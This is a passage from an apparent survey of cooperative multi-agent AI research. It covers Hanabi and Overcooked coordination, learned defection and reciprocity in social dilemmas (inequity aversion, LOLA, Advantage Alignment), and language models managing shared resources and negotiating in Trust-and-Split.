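Other-Play also requires the designer to supply the symmetries, and its guarantee holds only if the partner was trained with Other-Play too. Some private conventions survive because they treat all the colours alike. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Another agent could equally use any colour hint to mean "play your fourth card", and shuffling the colours would not rule out either convention. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved more generally that Other-Play can find several equally good but incompatible solutions and has no consistent way to choose among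 them. Adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as they formalised it, but they point out that research on coordination between strangers was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

### Overcooked

Both players in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, so they need no secret codes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version built for research, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. One layout is so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and in another neither cook can serve a soup alone.

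Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why self-play works better for competition than for cooperation. In a zero-sum game, an agent that expects perfect play from its opponent chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a game with a shared payoff, an agent that expects perfect play from its partner chooses a move that could earn both players 8, but both get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake. Expecting perfect play is therefore safe against an opponent but can lower the score shared with a partner.

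To train agents for human partners, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people for each of five layouts. They trained one network to imitate half of the recorded play and used it as a training partner for a new agent. They trained a second network to imitate the other half and used it as a test partner. Self-play agents did far worse with the test partner than with copies of themselves, and agents trained with an imitated human did much better with it. In one layout, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and stood waiting beside it while their partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept going round in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way.

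The same pattern appeared, less strongly, in a study with 60 people. The agent trained with an imitated human did better than the self-play agents in three layouts and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games from the main analysis, including many in which the person mostly got in the way, apparently to see how the agent would react. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

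The self-play agents may have failed only because they had seen too few situations in training. Carroll and colleagues considered whether an imitated human helps merely because its erratic play exposes the agent to more situations, but thought this unlikely. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that most failures with new partners in Overcooked do come from unfamiliar situations and not from deeper problems of coordination. They tested this by also training agents on situations that an unknown partner might create. They concluded that the original game is not a suitable test of coordination with strangers, and built a new version in which some tasks require players to work out a way of communicating as they play. Hanabi is therefore better evidence of the harm done by private conventions, since an agent in Overcooked can fail simply because its partner stands somewhere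 its copy never did in training.

### Training with many partners

An obvious remedy for an agent that fails because it has met only one kind of partner is to train it with more kinds. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this for Overcooked in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, which produced different conventions. To include different levels of skill, they saved three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained. They then trained a new agent with all 96 versions as partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

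The weaker partners were essential. The table below shows the average number of soups delivered with partners the agent had not trained with.

| Test partner | Trained with all 96 versions | Trained only with fully trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent that had practised only with experts was almost useless when paired with a novice. This fits Gessler and colleagues' explanation, because unskilled partners create many situations that never arise with experts.

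Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a range of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made the most deliveries, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a model that imitated human players. The result is impressive because Fictitious Co-Play uses no human data. However, the imitation model was based on only a few human games per layout, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

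Random starting points are a crude way to generate variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained an agent against a deliberately varied set of conventions and tested it with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Of four agents, only this one beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner, though only narrowly (p = 0.045). Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners.

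### Language models

Language models have learned from human writing, so they do not have to invent their own way of playing these games. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on Hanabi in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, depending on the number of players and the prompt. Experienced human players score roughly 18 to 23, and the best specialised programs score above 23 in self-play. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, while the others stayed below 10. The models' scores include points earned before a team lost its last life, so they would be lower under the official rules.

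The scores also depend on how the models are tested. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored only 6 points in the two-player game in an earlier benchmark, but 14.2 in Ramesh and colleagues' tests with a simple prompt. Adding each card's possible identities and strategic advice to the prompt usually helped the reasoning models but made nearly all the others worse. The models in the study, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and newer ones may play considerably better.

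When Ramesh and colleagues paired different language models, the mixed team scored between what the weaker and stronger models achieved with their own copies. Hu and colleagues' self-play agents, by contrast, fell from about 24 points to 2.5 in cross-play. The language models probably held up better because they learned about the game from much the same human writing and had never practised with copies of themselves long enough to develop private codes. They play Hanabi less well than the specialised agents but cope much better with unfamiliar partners.

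A team's score does not show whether its members understood each other, so *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) also grades what models say about one another's reasoning each time one of them gives a hint. It compares those grades with the game score.

*NestRL* (2026) uses Overcooked to test whether OpenAI's GPT-6.1 can adapt to a partner over time. The model plays five games in a row with each partner and receives a summary of what both cooks did in the earlier games. Some of the partners also adapt. The models that Carroll and colleagues trained to imitate humans could not adapt, although the real people in their study quickly learned to work around an agent's habits.

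### What carries over to mixed motives

Some of these skills matter just as much when interests conflict. A negotiator has to infer what the other side wants from the offers it makes, much as Ben infers from Ann's hint what he is holding. Agents from different developers will also meet without having trained together, so self-play scores are no better a guide in mixed-motive settings. (Melting Pot and Concordia, two later test suites, examine unfamiliar partners under mixed motives.)

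When players share a score, none of them can gain by lying or breaking a promise, so Hanabi and Overcooked cannot test how agents handle trust, deception and commitment. Baumann calls the fully cooperative setting "a particularly easy case". Honesty is even easier in Hanabi, because the rules require every hint to be true.

Players gain nothing by free-riding in Overcooked either, because work carries no penalty and idleness brings no private reward. Carroll and colleagues did find that agents trained from the start with a competent imitation of a human player often never learned to cook well and left the work to their partner. This resembled free-riding, but it was a failure of learning, since the agents would have scored higher by helping. The researchers largely fixed it by starting the training with self-play and introducing the imitated human gradually.

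Real partners may care about something other than the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores this preference and adds onions to the person's soup, making a mixture worth nothing to either of them. The people who spent their games obstructing Carroll and colleagues' agents also had aims of their own. Leaving out those games makes sense in a study of coordination, but a test for mixed motives would have to include them.

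Like the agent trained on total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, Strouse and colleagues' agent could be exploited. It learned to do nearly all the work when paired with untrained partners, which contribute little. If effort lowered a player's own payoff, a capable partner could hold back on purpose and let the agent cook for both.

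## Social dilemmas with learning agents: how defection and reciprocity are learned

Bill and Rose can end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma without understanding it, because a simple learning rule will take them there. Suppose Bill cooperates with probability p and Rose with probability q. Weighting each of Bill's payoffs by the probability of its outcome gives him an average of

2pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 2q.

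Many learning programs improve by following a gradient, the rate at which the payoff changes as the program adjusts one of its own settings. Bill's setting is p, and his gradient is −1 for every value of q, so each update lowers p even if Rose always cooperates. Her cooperation adds 2q to his payoff, but that term doesn't contain p, so it doesn't affect his gradient. Rose's gradient in q is also −1, so both learn to defect and each gets a payoff of 1.

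This is independent learning, in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as a fixed part of its surroundings. If Bill and Rose each received the sum of their payoffs, 2 + p + q, both gradients would be +1 and both would learn to cooperate. But they would also learn to cooperate with a partner that exploits them, as the earlier table of summed payoffs showed.

Repeating the game does not necessarily lead learning agents to cooperate. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners on an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could remember the previous round, and a reward in the next round counted for 0.96 of the same reward now, far above the threshold of 1/2 at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium. The paper's payoffs are Bill and Rose's minus 3. With 3 added back, the agents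 averaged only 1.02 a round, almost exactly the payoff for constant defection.

### Defection over many steps

Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma takes a single move, whereas a fishing crew overfishes over a whole season and must also learn how to fish. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) models such dilemmas as Markov games, in which cooperation and defection are policies an agent carries out over many steps.

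To check whether a game is a sequential social dilemma, researchers play policies they class as cooperative or defecting against each other and record the average returns in a two-by-two table. Let R be the return from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting against a cooperator and S from cooperating with a defector. The game qualifies if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S (so that taking turns to exploit each other is worse than cooperating), and there is a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

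In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Either can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out, trained independent learners for 40 million steps, and measured aggression by the rate of firing. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less so when apples were plentiful or removals were short. When the rate of firing changed during training, it almost always went up.

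Their second game, Wolfpack, rewards cooperation more directly. Two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both are nearby. Increasing this bonus led to more joint hunting. Some wolves learned to find each other before hunting together, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to how hard each skill is to learn. Defecting in Gathering requires hitting a moving rival, which is harder than picking apples, while cooperating in Wolfpack requires hunting with a partner, which is harder than hunting alone. A payoff table leaves out how hard each policy is to learn, so no one could have predicted the difference from the table alone.

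More surprisingly, Leibo and colleagues found that agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more readily in both games, even though patience helps sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that this happened in Gathering because the benefit of removing a rival comes only after the shot. The agents also chose their actions based on what they could currently see, so they had little means of punishing a partner for a past attack.

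### Harvest, Cleanup and inequity aversion

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended this research to groups of five. In their game Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot grows a new apple with probability 0.05 if at least three apples remain within two squares, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and never if there are none. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but a patch the group strips bare is lost for the rest of the episode.

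In their other game, Cleanup, agents must clean a river to keep apples growing in an orchard, because the apples stop growing when too much waste builds up. Cleaning earns nothing, and an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans, so each does best if others do the work. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Independent learners did badly in both. *SocialJax* (2025) is a recent suite for evaluating agents in games of this kind.

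A shared reward might look like the obvious solution, but Hughes and colleagues point to what researchers call the lazy agent problem. When five agents share a score, each receives points for what the other four do, and it becomes hard to learn whether its own actions contributed anything. They instead kept the rewards separate and added a dislike of unequal outcomes, borrowing a model from behavioural economics. With two players, an agent's modified reward is

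own payoff − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far it is ahead itself).

Hughes and colleagues describe the α term as a crude model of envy and the β term as a crude model of guilt. In larger groups, each penalty is averaged over the other agents.

Suppose Bill feels guilt with β = 1/2 and no envy. Exploiting Rose then brings him 3 − 3/2 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 he gets from mutual cooperation. His other payoffs are unchanged, and his gradient becomes 1.5q − 1. He therefore learns to cooperate if Rose already cooperates more than two-thirds of the time, and otherwise learns to defect. Guilt has removed his greed, but he still has reason to fear being exploited. Adding envy with α = 1/2 raises the threshold from 2/3 to 5/6, because it lowers his payoff when he is exploited. Envy helps only if an agent can reduce the inequality, for example by punishing the player who is ahead.

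In Harvest and Cleanup, rewards arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The two feelings had very different effects:

| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | Large rise in collective return when all five agents had it | No improvement |
| **Harvest** | Small improvement | Much larger improvement, even when only one of the five agents had it |

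In Cleanup, groups of guilty agents settled into a pattern where two of them consistently cleaned. Cleaning relieves guilt quickly because it produces apples for the others. In Harvest, an envious agent fined those who picked too much, and they learned to pick less. But each fine destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and the group lost a large part of its gains to fines.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that inequity aversion works partly as an early warning, because the penalty comes soon after a selfish act, while the damage to the orchard may take much longer to appear.

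Guilt and envy both have drawbacks as a basis for cooperation. Guilt worked well in Cleanup only when most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents were "quite exploitable". In a separate two-player test, guilty agents pressed a button that gave away their own apples. Envious agents pressed one that removed apples from a richer player, although they gained nothing by it. An agent that has learned to enforce fairness through envy may also make others worse off for no benefit.

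### Opponent shaping

Inequity aversion changes what an agent values, whereas opponent shaping lets it stay selfish but makes it consider how its actions affect what the other agents learn. In Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent assumes that its partner is about to make one independent learning update and aims for a high payoff after that update.

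Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings that determine Bill's and Rose's policies, and V₁ and V₂ their average payoffs. An independent learner changes θ₁ in proportion to ∂V₁/∂θ₁, the gradient of its own payoff. With one setting per player, LOLA changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

where η is the size of the update that Bill expects Rose to make. The extra term multiplies two things: how much Bill gains when Rose's setting rises, and how much a rise in his own setting increases her incentive to raise hers. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses this second factor. A LOLA agent does more than predict its partner's next update, because it treats that update as something its own policy can change.

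In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, LOLA's extra term makes no difference. Rose's payoff is 1 − q + 2p, so her gradient in q is −1 whatever Bill does. Bill therefore cannot influence what she learns, so LOLA defects like any independent learner.

Repetition gives him a way to influence her. As a simplified example, suppose Bill copies Rose's previous move with probability r and otherwise defects, while Rose cooperates with probability q in every round. Bill then cooperates with probability rq. Putting rq in place of p gives

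V₁ = 1 + (2 − r)q and V₂ = 1 + (2r − 1)q.

Rose's gradient is now 2r − 1, so she learns to cooperate if Bill copies her more than half the time. If Bill learns independently, his gradient in r is −q. He loses points by copying her cooperation, so he learns to copy it less often, and once r falls below 1/2 she learns to defect. This is one way independent learners can miss a cooperative equilibrium.

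With LOLA, Bill gains 2 − r for each unit by which q rises, and each unit of r raises Rose's gradient by 2. His total gradient is therefore

−q + 2η(2 − r).

The second part is always positive and pushes Bill toward copying her, which is tit-for-tat. When both cooperate fully, r and q are 1 and the total is −1 + 2η, so in this example the second part is large enough to give him a reason to keep copying her only if η is above 1/2.

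Foerster and colleagues' agents had more freedom than this, with separate probabilities for the first round and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for independent learners, and averaged 1.94 a round. (Constant defection partly resembles tit-for-tat, since both defect after a defection, which may explain why the lower figure isn't closer to zero.)

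They also paired different learning rules. With 3 added to their payoffs, the results were as follows, with Bill's payoff first.

| | Rose learns independently | Rose uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill learns independently** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **Bill uses LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

Bill does better with LOLA whichever rule Rose uses, so in this experiment a selfish developer would choose the rule that leads to cooperation. But LOLA also takes advantage of a simpler partner, earning 1.72 while the partner gets 1.46, and Foerster and colleagues expect that other methods could exploit LOLA in turn. A version that looked one level further ahead failed to exploit it, but they did not test opponents that search for weaknesses without using gradients.

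### The costs of shaping

In its basic form, LOLA needs access to the partner's parameters, which a competitor has good reason to hide. It also relies on second derivatives, which are hard to estimate from samples of play. When the agents had to estimate them, their probability of playing tit-for-tat fell from 81% to 66%.

Foerster and colleagues tested a harder case, the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2. If both take everything, each averages zero. Independent learners ignored the colours. LOLA agents with access to each other's settings took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer the settings from the partner's behaviour, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected if they ignored colour.

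Another weakness is the assumption that the partner learns independently, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. Each then tries to shape the other without allowing for being shaped itself. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and notes that LOLA can push agents away from outcomes where learning ought to settle. As *LOQA* (2024) recounts, COLA was designed to remove the false assumption, while an alternative called Stable Opponent Shaping blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees. (Researchers have since applied a further shaping method, Advantage Alignment, to language models that negotiate.)

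A third party can do the shaping instead. Baumann trained a planning agent that looks ahead to the players' next updates to choose extra rewards and penalties for them. Players that would otherwise have learned to defect learned to cooperate. In some games they kept cooperating after the planner was switched off, while in others they needed continuing intervention. The players' gradients may explain the difference. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each player's gradient returns to −1 as soon as the extra rewards and penalties stop. In a Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the planner only has to get the players there.

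Letting agents reward each other directly makes deception easier. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, warns that an agent may then be led to adopt a policy against its own interests without detecting this. Most of the methods in that review assume groups of identical or very similar agents, so their success there is weak evidence that they would be safe with a partner that uses rewards to manipulate.

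### When cooperation has more than one meaning

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) studies games in which agents that want to cooperate cannot easily agree on what cooperation is, unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose Bill and Rose want to attend a concert together, but each must choose between Bach and Stravinsky without knowing the other's choice.

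| | Rose chooses Bach | Rose chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bill chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both concerts are equilibria, and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. Bach has the higher total payoff, 5 compared with 4, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. If the players alternate between the concerts, they average 3 and 1.5, and the product of their payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. Each of these three arrangements follows from a reasonable, impartial principle.

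Bill and Rose's concert game has no obvious solution because its payoffs are asymmetric. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, a coin toss that both could see would give each 2.5 on average, and it would be the right choice under every impartial principle. The two friends choosing a meeting place in the first section could settle their disagreement the same way.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an early draft of the study by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports 40 runs of LOLA on a repeated game of Bach or Stravinsky. Agents from the same run averaged payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34, close to the best they could jointly achieve. Agents from different runs averaged only 1.30 and 0.70, because some runs had settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternating. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs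 cooperated without difficulty.

The researchers also tested a form of tit-for-tat designed for complex games. It trains one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, and switches to punishment when it detects a defection. The designer has to specify what counts as cooperation, such as maximising the total payoff or favouring equality. When separately trained agents both maximised the total, their average payoffs were 3.87 and 0.97. When both favoured equality, each got 2. When one maximised the total and the other favoured equality, both got 0.

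Hanabi agents with different private conventions fail in a similar way, but they would be content with any shared convention, whereas Bill and Rose each have a reason to hold out. Stastny and colleagues' draft compares trained agents to a buyer's representative who is authorized to pay at most 16,000 dollars for a house. If the seller knows this, the limit helps the buyer. But if the seller has also made a binding commitment to accept no less than 19,000, there is no sale. A policy fixed in training can act as this kind of commitment, so agents that are able to commit can still fail because they have committed to incompatible deals.

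Agents can also mistake disagreement for bad faith. In a version of the Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues observed agents classifying some of their partner's moves as defection and punishing them, even though the partner was following its own impartial principle.

### Adapting to the partner's norm

Their remedy is an agent that accepts several principles. It starts with one, and if its partner seems to be following a different principle, it picks again at random from its list. It punishes only if it detects a real defection. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common.

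This flexibility has a drawback. In one variant in the draft, the agents announce their lists before play and choose at random from the principles they share. The table below compares accepting both principles with insisting on the one that favours oneself.

| | Rose accepts both | Rose insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Bill insists on the highest total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

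If Rose is flexible, Bill gets 4 by insisting and 3 by being flexible. If Bill is flexible, Rose gets 2 by insisting and 1.5 by being flexible. If both insist, both get nothing. This is a game of Chicken, so a developer can pressure the other side to yield by showing that its own agent will never compromise.

Stastny and colleagues argue that better design cannot remove the conflict between avoiding exploitation and cooperating with a wide range of partners. Suppose Bill follows an equilibrium strategy for Bach, and Rose follows one for Stravinsky. Bill cannot average more than 2 a round, which is his payoff in the Stravinsky equilibrium. If he could, he would gain by switching to his Bach strategy there, so it would not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, Rose cannot average more than 1, her payoff in the Bach equilibrium. Compared with either concert, even this best case leaves one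 of them worse off and neither better off. To do better with partners who follow other norms, an agent must give up playing an equilibrium strategy, which leaves it open to exploitation.

The experiments assume that both agents know each other's payoffs. Otherwise, Rose could exaggerate how much she dislikes Bach, and a flexible Bill would have to decide whether to believe her. The designers also wrote the lists of principles by hand. Agents that could discuss which principle to use might need less preparation. Stastny and colleagues leave this possibility to future research.

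### Language models and a shared resource

Language models can discuss such questions, and they start with knowledge of human norms that agents trained from scratch lack. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether this is enough to keep them from exhausting a shared resource. Five agents harvest from a common stock over many rounds and can talk to one another. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that all five run on the same language model and that the simulation has three scenarios.

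Only the largest and most powerful models ever sustained the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication was key to the successes. The test used models available in 2024, so the figures do not indicate how well current models would do. Because every agent in a group is a copy of the same model, the test also has the limits of self-play.

A collapse in GovSim could have a different cause from one in Harvest, where independent learners follow a gradient toward overuse. A language model may be acting to preserve the stock but miscalculate how much it can take. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after the harvest doubles by the next month. Five boats can then take 10 tonnes each, 50 in total, without shrinking the stock. To address possible miscalculation, the researchers tried a prompt that tells each agent the sustainable limit and warns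 that the resource will shrink if everyone exceeds it. The prompt doesn't change the incentives, because an agent that takes 15 tonnes while the others take 10 still catches more that month. It can therefore help an agent that miscalculates, but it gives a purely selfish agent no new reason to take less.

Later studies of language models in shared-resource dilemmas have focused on institutions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines self-governance in a GovSim commons and cites research by Faulkner and colleagues on elected leaders, by Dante on sanctions, and by Ren and colleagues on reputation. Like contracts, these institutions can change what an agent gains by defecting, so they could work even on agents with no preference for cooperation. Evaluations of them also have to measure more than whether the resource survives. In Harvest,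 a single envious agent was enough to save the apples, but its fines used up much of what the group had gained.

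## Trust-and-Split: language models that negotiate with private information

The agents in GovSim relied on whatever sense of fairness they had absorbed from human writing. Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, which could strengthen or weaken that sense. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* by training small open models on three two-player games. In their main game, Trust-and-Split, each player has information that the other needs, and can lie about it.

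### A round of the game

The players divide ten coins. Each is dealt a different hand from rock, paper and scissors and cannot see the other's. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. A player with rock cannot tell whether its partner has paper or scissors, so it doesn't know whether a coin is worth 1 point or 10 to itself.

The players take turns to send one message each, in which they can write anything. Then both propose simultaneously how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to ten or less, each player gets the number they proposed. If they add up to more, the players share the coins in proportion to their proposals. Both then see the hands and the proposals, so they learn of any lie before the next round. A game lasts ten rounds, and over many rounds each player gets the winning hand half the time.

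If the players always give all ten coins to whoever values them more, that player gets 100 points and the other gets 0. Each averages 50 points when they alternate roles. If both always claim all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. They would average the same if they split the coins evenly without talking.

If only one player is greedy, it gets 100 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, an average of 52.5. Its cooperative partner gets 50 and 0, an average of 25.

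| | Rose cooperates | Rose is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Bill is greedy** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a weak temptation. Greed gains a player 2.5 points a round and costs the other 25, so an agent that valued its partner's payoff even a little more than a tenth as much as its own would cooperate. (In the dilemma with the caps, the threshold was a half.)

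### What independent learning does to language models

Piche and colleagues also used two simpler games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they called the actions A and B to keep the models from recognising the game. In the other, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each player knows how much the other values each item, but they cannot talk.

The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, by independent learning in self-play. All of them ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first scored higher than constant defection would, but lost that advantage during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models improved for a while before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and became greedy without improving first. Any tendency to cooperate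 that the models had learned from human text disappeared when they were trained on their own rewards, even where a slight concern for the partner would have been enough to sustain cooperation.

The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split still told each other truthfully which hand they held, and then claimed all ten coins. Judging by the payoffs, they were probably honest because lying brings no benefit when the partner will claim everything whatever it hears. The agents would have scored well on an evaluation that checked only whether their messages were true.

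### Advantage Alignment

Opponent shaping is one way out of this trap, but LOLA is impractical for a language model because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues had developed with much smaller networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

An agent's advantage in a round is how much better it did than it does on average from the same position. Independent learning makes an action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Let Aₜ be Bill's advantage in round t and Bₜ be Rose's. Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ in Bill's update with

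Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …).

The part in brackets adds up how well Bill has done in earlier rounds, with a discount γ that gives recent rounds more weight. Bₜ measures how well the current round turned out for Rose. The designer sets β, the weight of the whole extra term. When β = 0, the method is the same as independent learning.

Since the extra term is a product, its sign depends on both factors. If Bill has been doing well, the term favours actions that help Rose and discourages those that hurt her. If he has been doing badly, it does the reverse.

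The cap game shows how this leads to reciprocity. Suppose Bill and Rose each cooperate half the time at first, so each averages 1.5. If we count only immediate payoffs, Bill's advantage in a round is his payoff minus 1.5. Set γ to 1 and β to 2, and look back only one round. By cooperating instead of defecting, Bill lowers his current advantage by 1 and raises Rose's by 2, so the total effect on his update is −1 + 4Aₜ₋₁.

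| Previous round | Bill's advantage in it | Effect of cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.5 | +1 |
| Only Rose cooperated | 1.5 | +5 |
| Both defected | −0.5 | −3 |
| Only Bill cooperated | −1.5 | −7 |

Bill learns to cooperate after Rose has cooperated and to defect after she has defected, which is tit-for-tat. Without the extra term, the last column would be −1 in every row and he would always defect. With β at 1 or below, he would have no incentive to keep up mutual cooperation. (Piche and colleagues also report trouble when β is too large. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, and agents can then raise the extra term by doing badly themselves.)

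Duque and colleagues derive the term by assuming that the partner learns to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. Bill cannot adjust Rose's policy directly, but his later moves affect how much reward her earlier ones bring her. If one of her actions left him better off, he can make that action rewarding for her by being generous afterwards. Duque and colleagues also proved that LOLA, under certain conditions, multiplies the two agents' advantages in a similar way. Advantage Alignment does so without second derivatives, and its agents likewise learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

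Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term vanishes when the agents are already at a Nash equilibrium. Mutual greed is an equilibrium, so the method can steer agents toward cooperation while they are still exploring, but not once they have settled on greed.

Training language models required two further changes. Piche and colleagues had the agents play several games from the same random seed, and so with the same hands, and estimated advantages by comparing each game's result with the average of the others. They also had the agent play about half its games against earlier versions of itself. Without the shared seeds, agents did not learn to cooperate in Trust-and-Split, and without the earlier versions, they became greedy in Split No-Comm. Removing the Advantage Alignment term made agents greedy in every run of all three games.

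### How the agents fare against one another

The researchers could write an always-cooperate program for the simpler games, but Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so they had to train cooperative partners. They trained these partners to maximize the sum of both players' rewards. The table shows average points per round for agents trained from the same Qwen model in three ways, with the row agent's score first.

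| | Greedy partner | Summed-reward partner | Advantage Alignment partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy (independent learning)** | 27.5, 27.5 | 50.6, 17.5 | 30.0, 26.2 |
| **Summed reward** | 17.5, 50.6 | 49.9, 49.9 | 37.1, 44.9 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2, 30.0 | 44.9, 37.1 | 41.6, 41.6 |

Agents trained on the summed reward play almost perfectly with each other but earn only 17.5 against a greedy partner. A simple cooperator that claimed all the coins whenever it held the winning hand would get 25, so these agents must have conceded coins even when the coins were worth more to them than to their partner. As in the cap game with summed payoffs, training never gave them a reason to retaliate.

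Advantage Alignment agents lose little to greedy ones, scoring 26.2 to the greedy agents' 30.0. These scores are close to what tit-for-tat would produce over ten rounds. A tit-for-tat player that cooperated only in the first round would average 27.25, and its greedy partner would get 30.0.

The table can also be read as a game between two developers who each choose a training method. If one chooses Advantage Alignment, the other does best to choose it too, scoring 41.6 rather than the 37.1 or 30.0 it would get from the alternatives. If one chooses the summed reward, the other gains slightly by choosing greed. If one chooses greed, the other's best reply is greed, by 27.5 to 26.2. It is therefore stable for both to choose Advantage Alignment and also stable for both to choose greed, just as reciprocity and mutual defection are both stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

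These scores are averages over eight training runs, and two of the Advantage Alignment runs turned greedy. If those two scored 27.5 with copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46. The greedy runs may also explain why Advantage Alignment agents appear to exploit cooperative partners, earning 44.9 while the partners earn 37.1. If those two runs treated cooperators the way the independent learners did, that would be enough to produce the whole gap.

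In Split No-Comm, Advantage Alignment agents reached about 86% of the highest possible joint payoff when playing copies of themselves, and again lost only slightly to greedy players. Asking an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either splitting game, even though the prompts defined cooperating and defecting.

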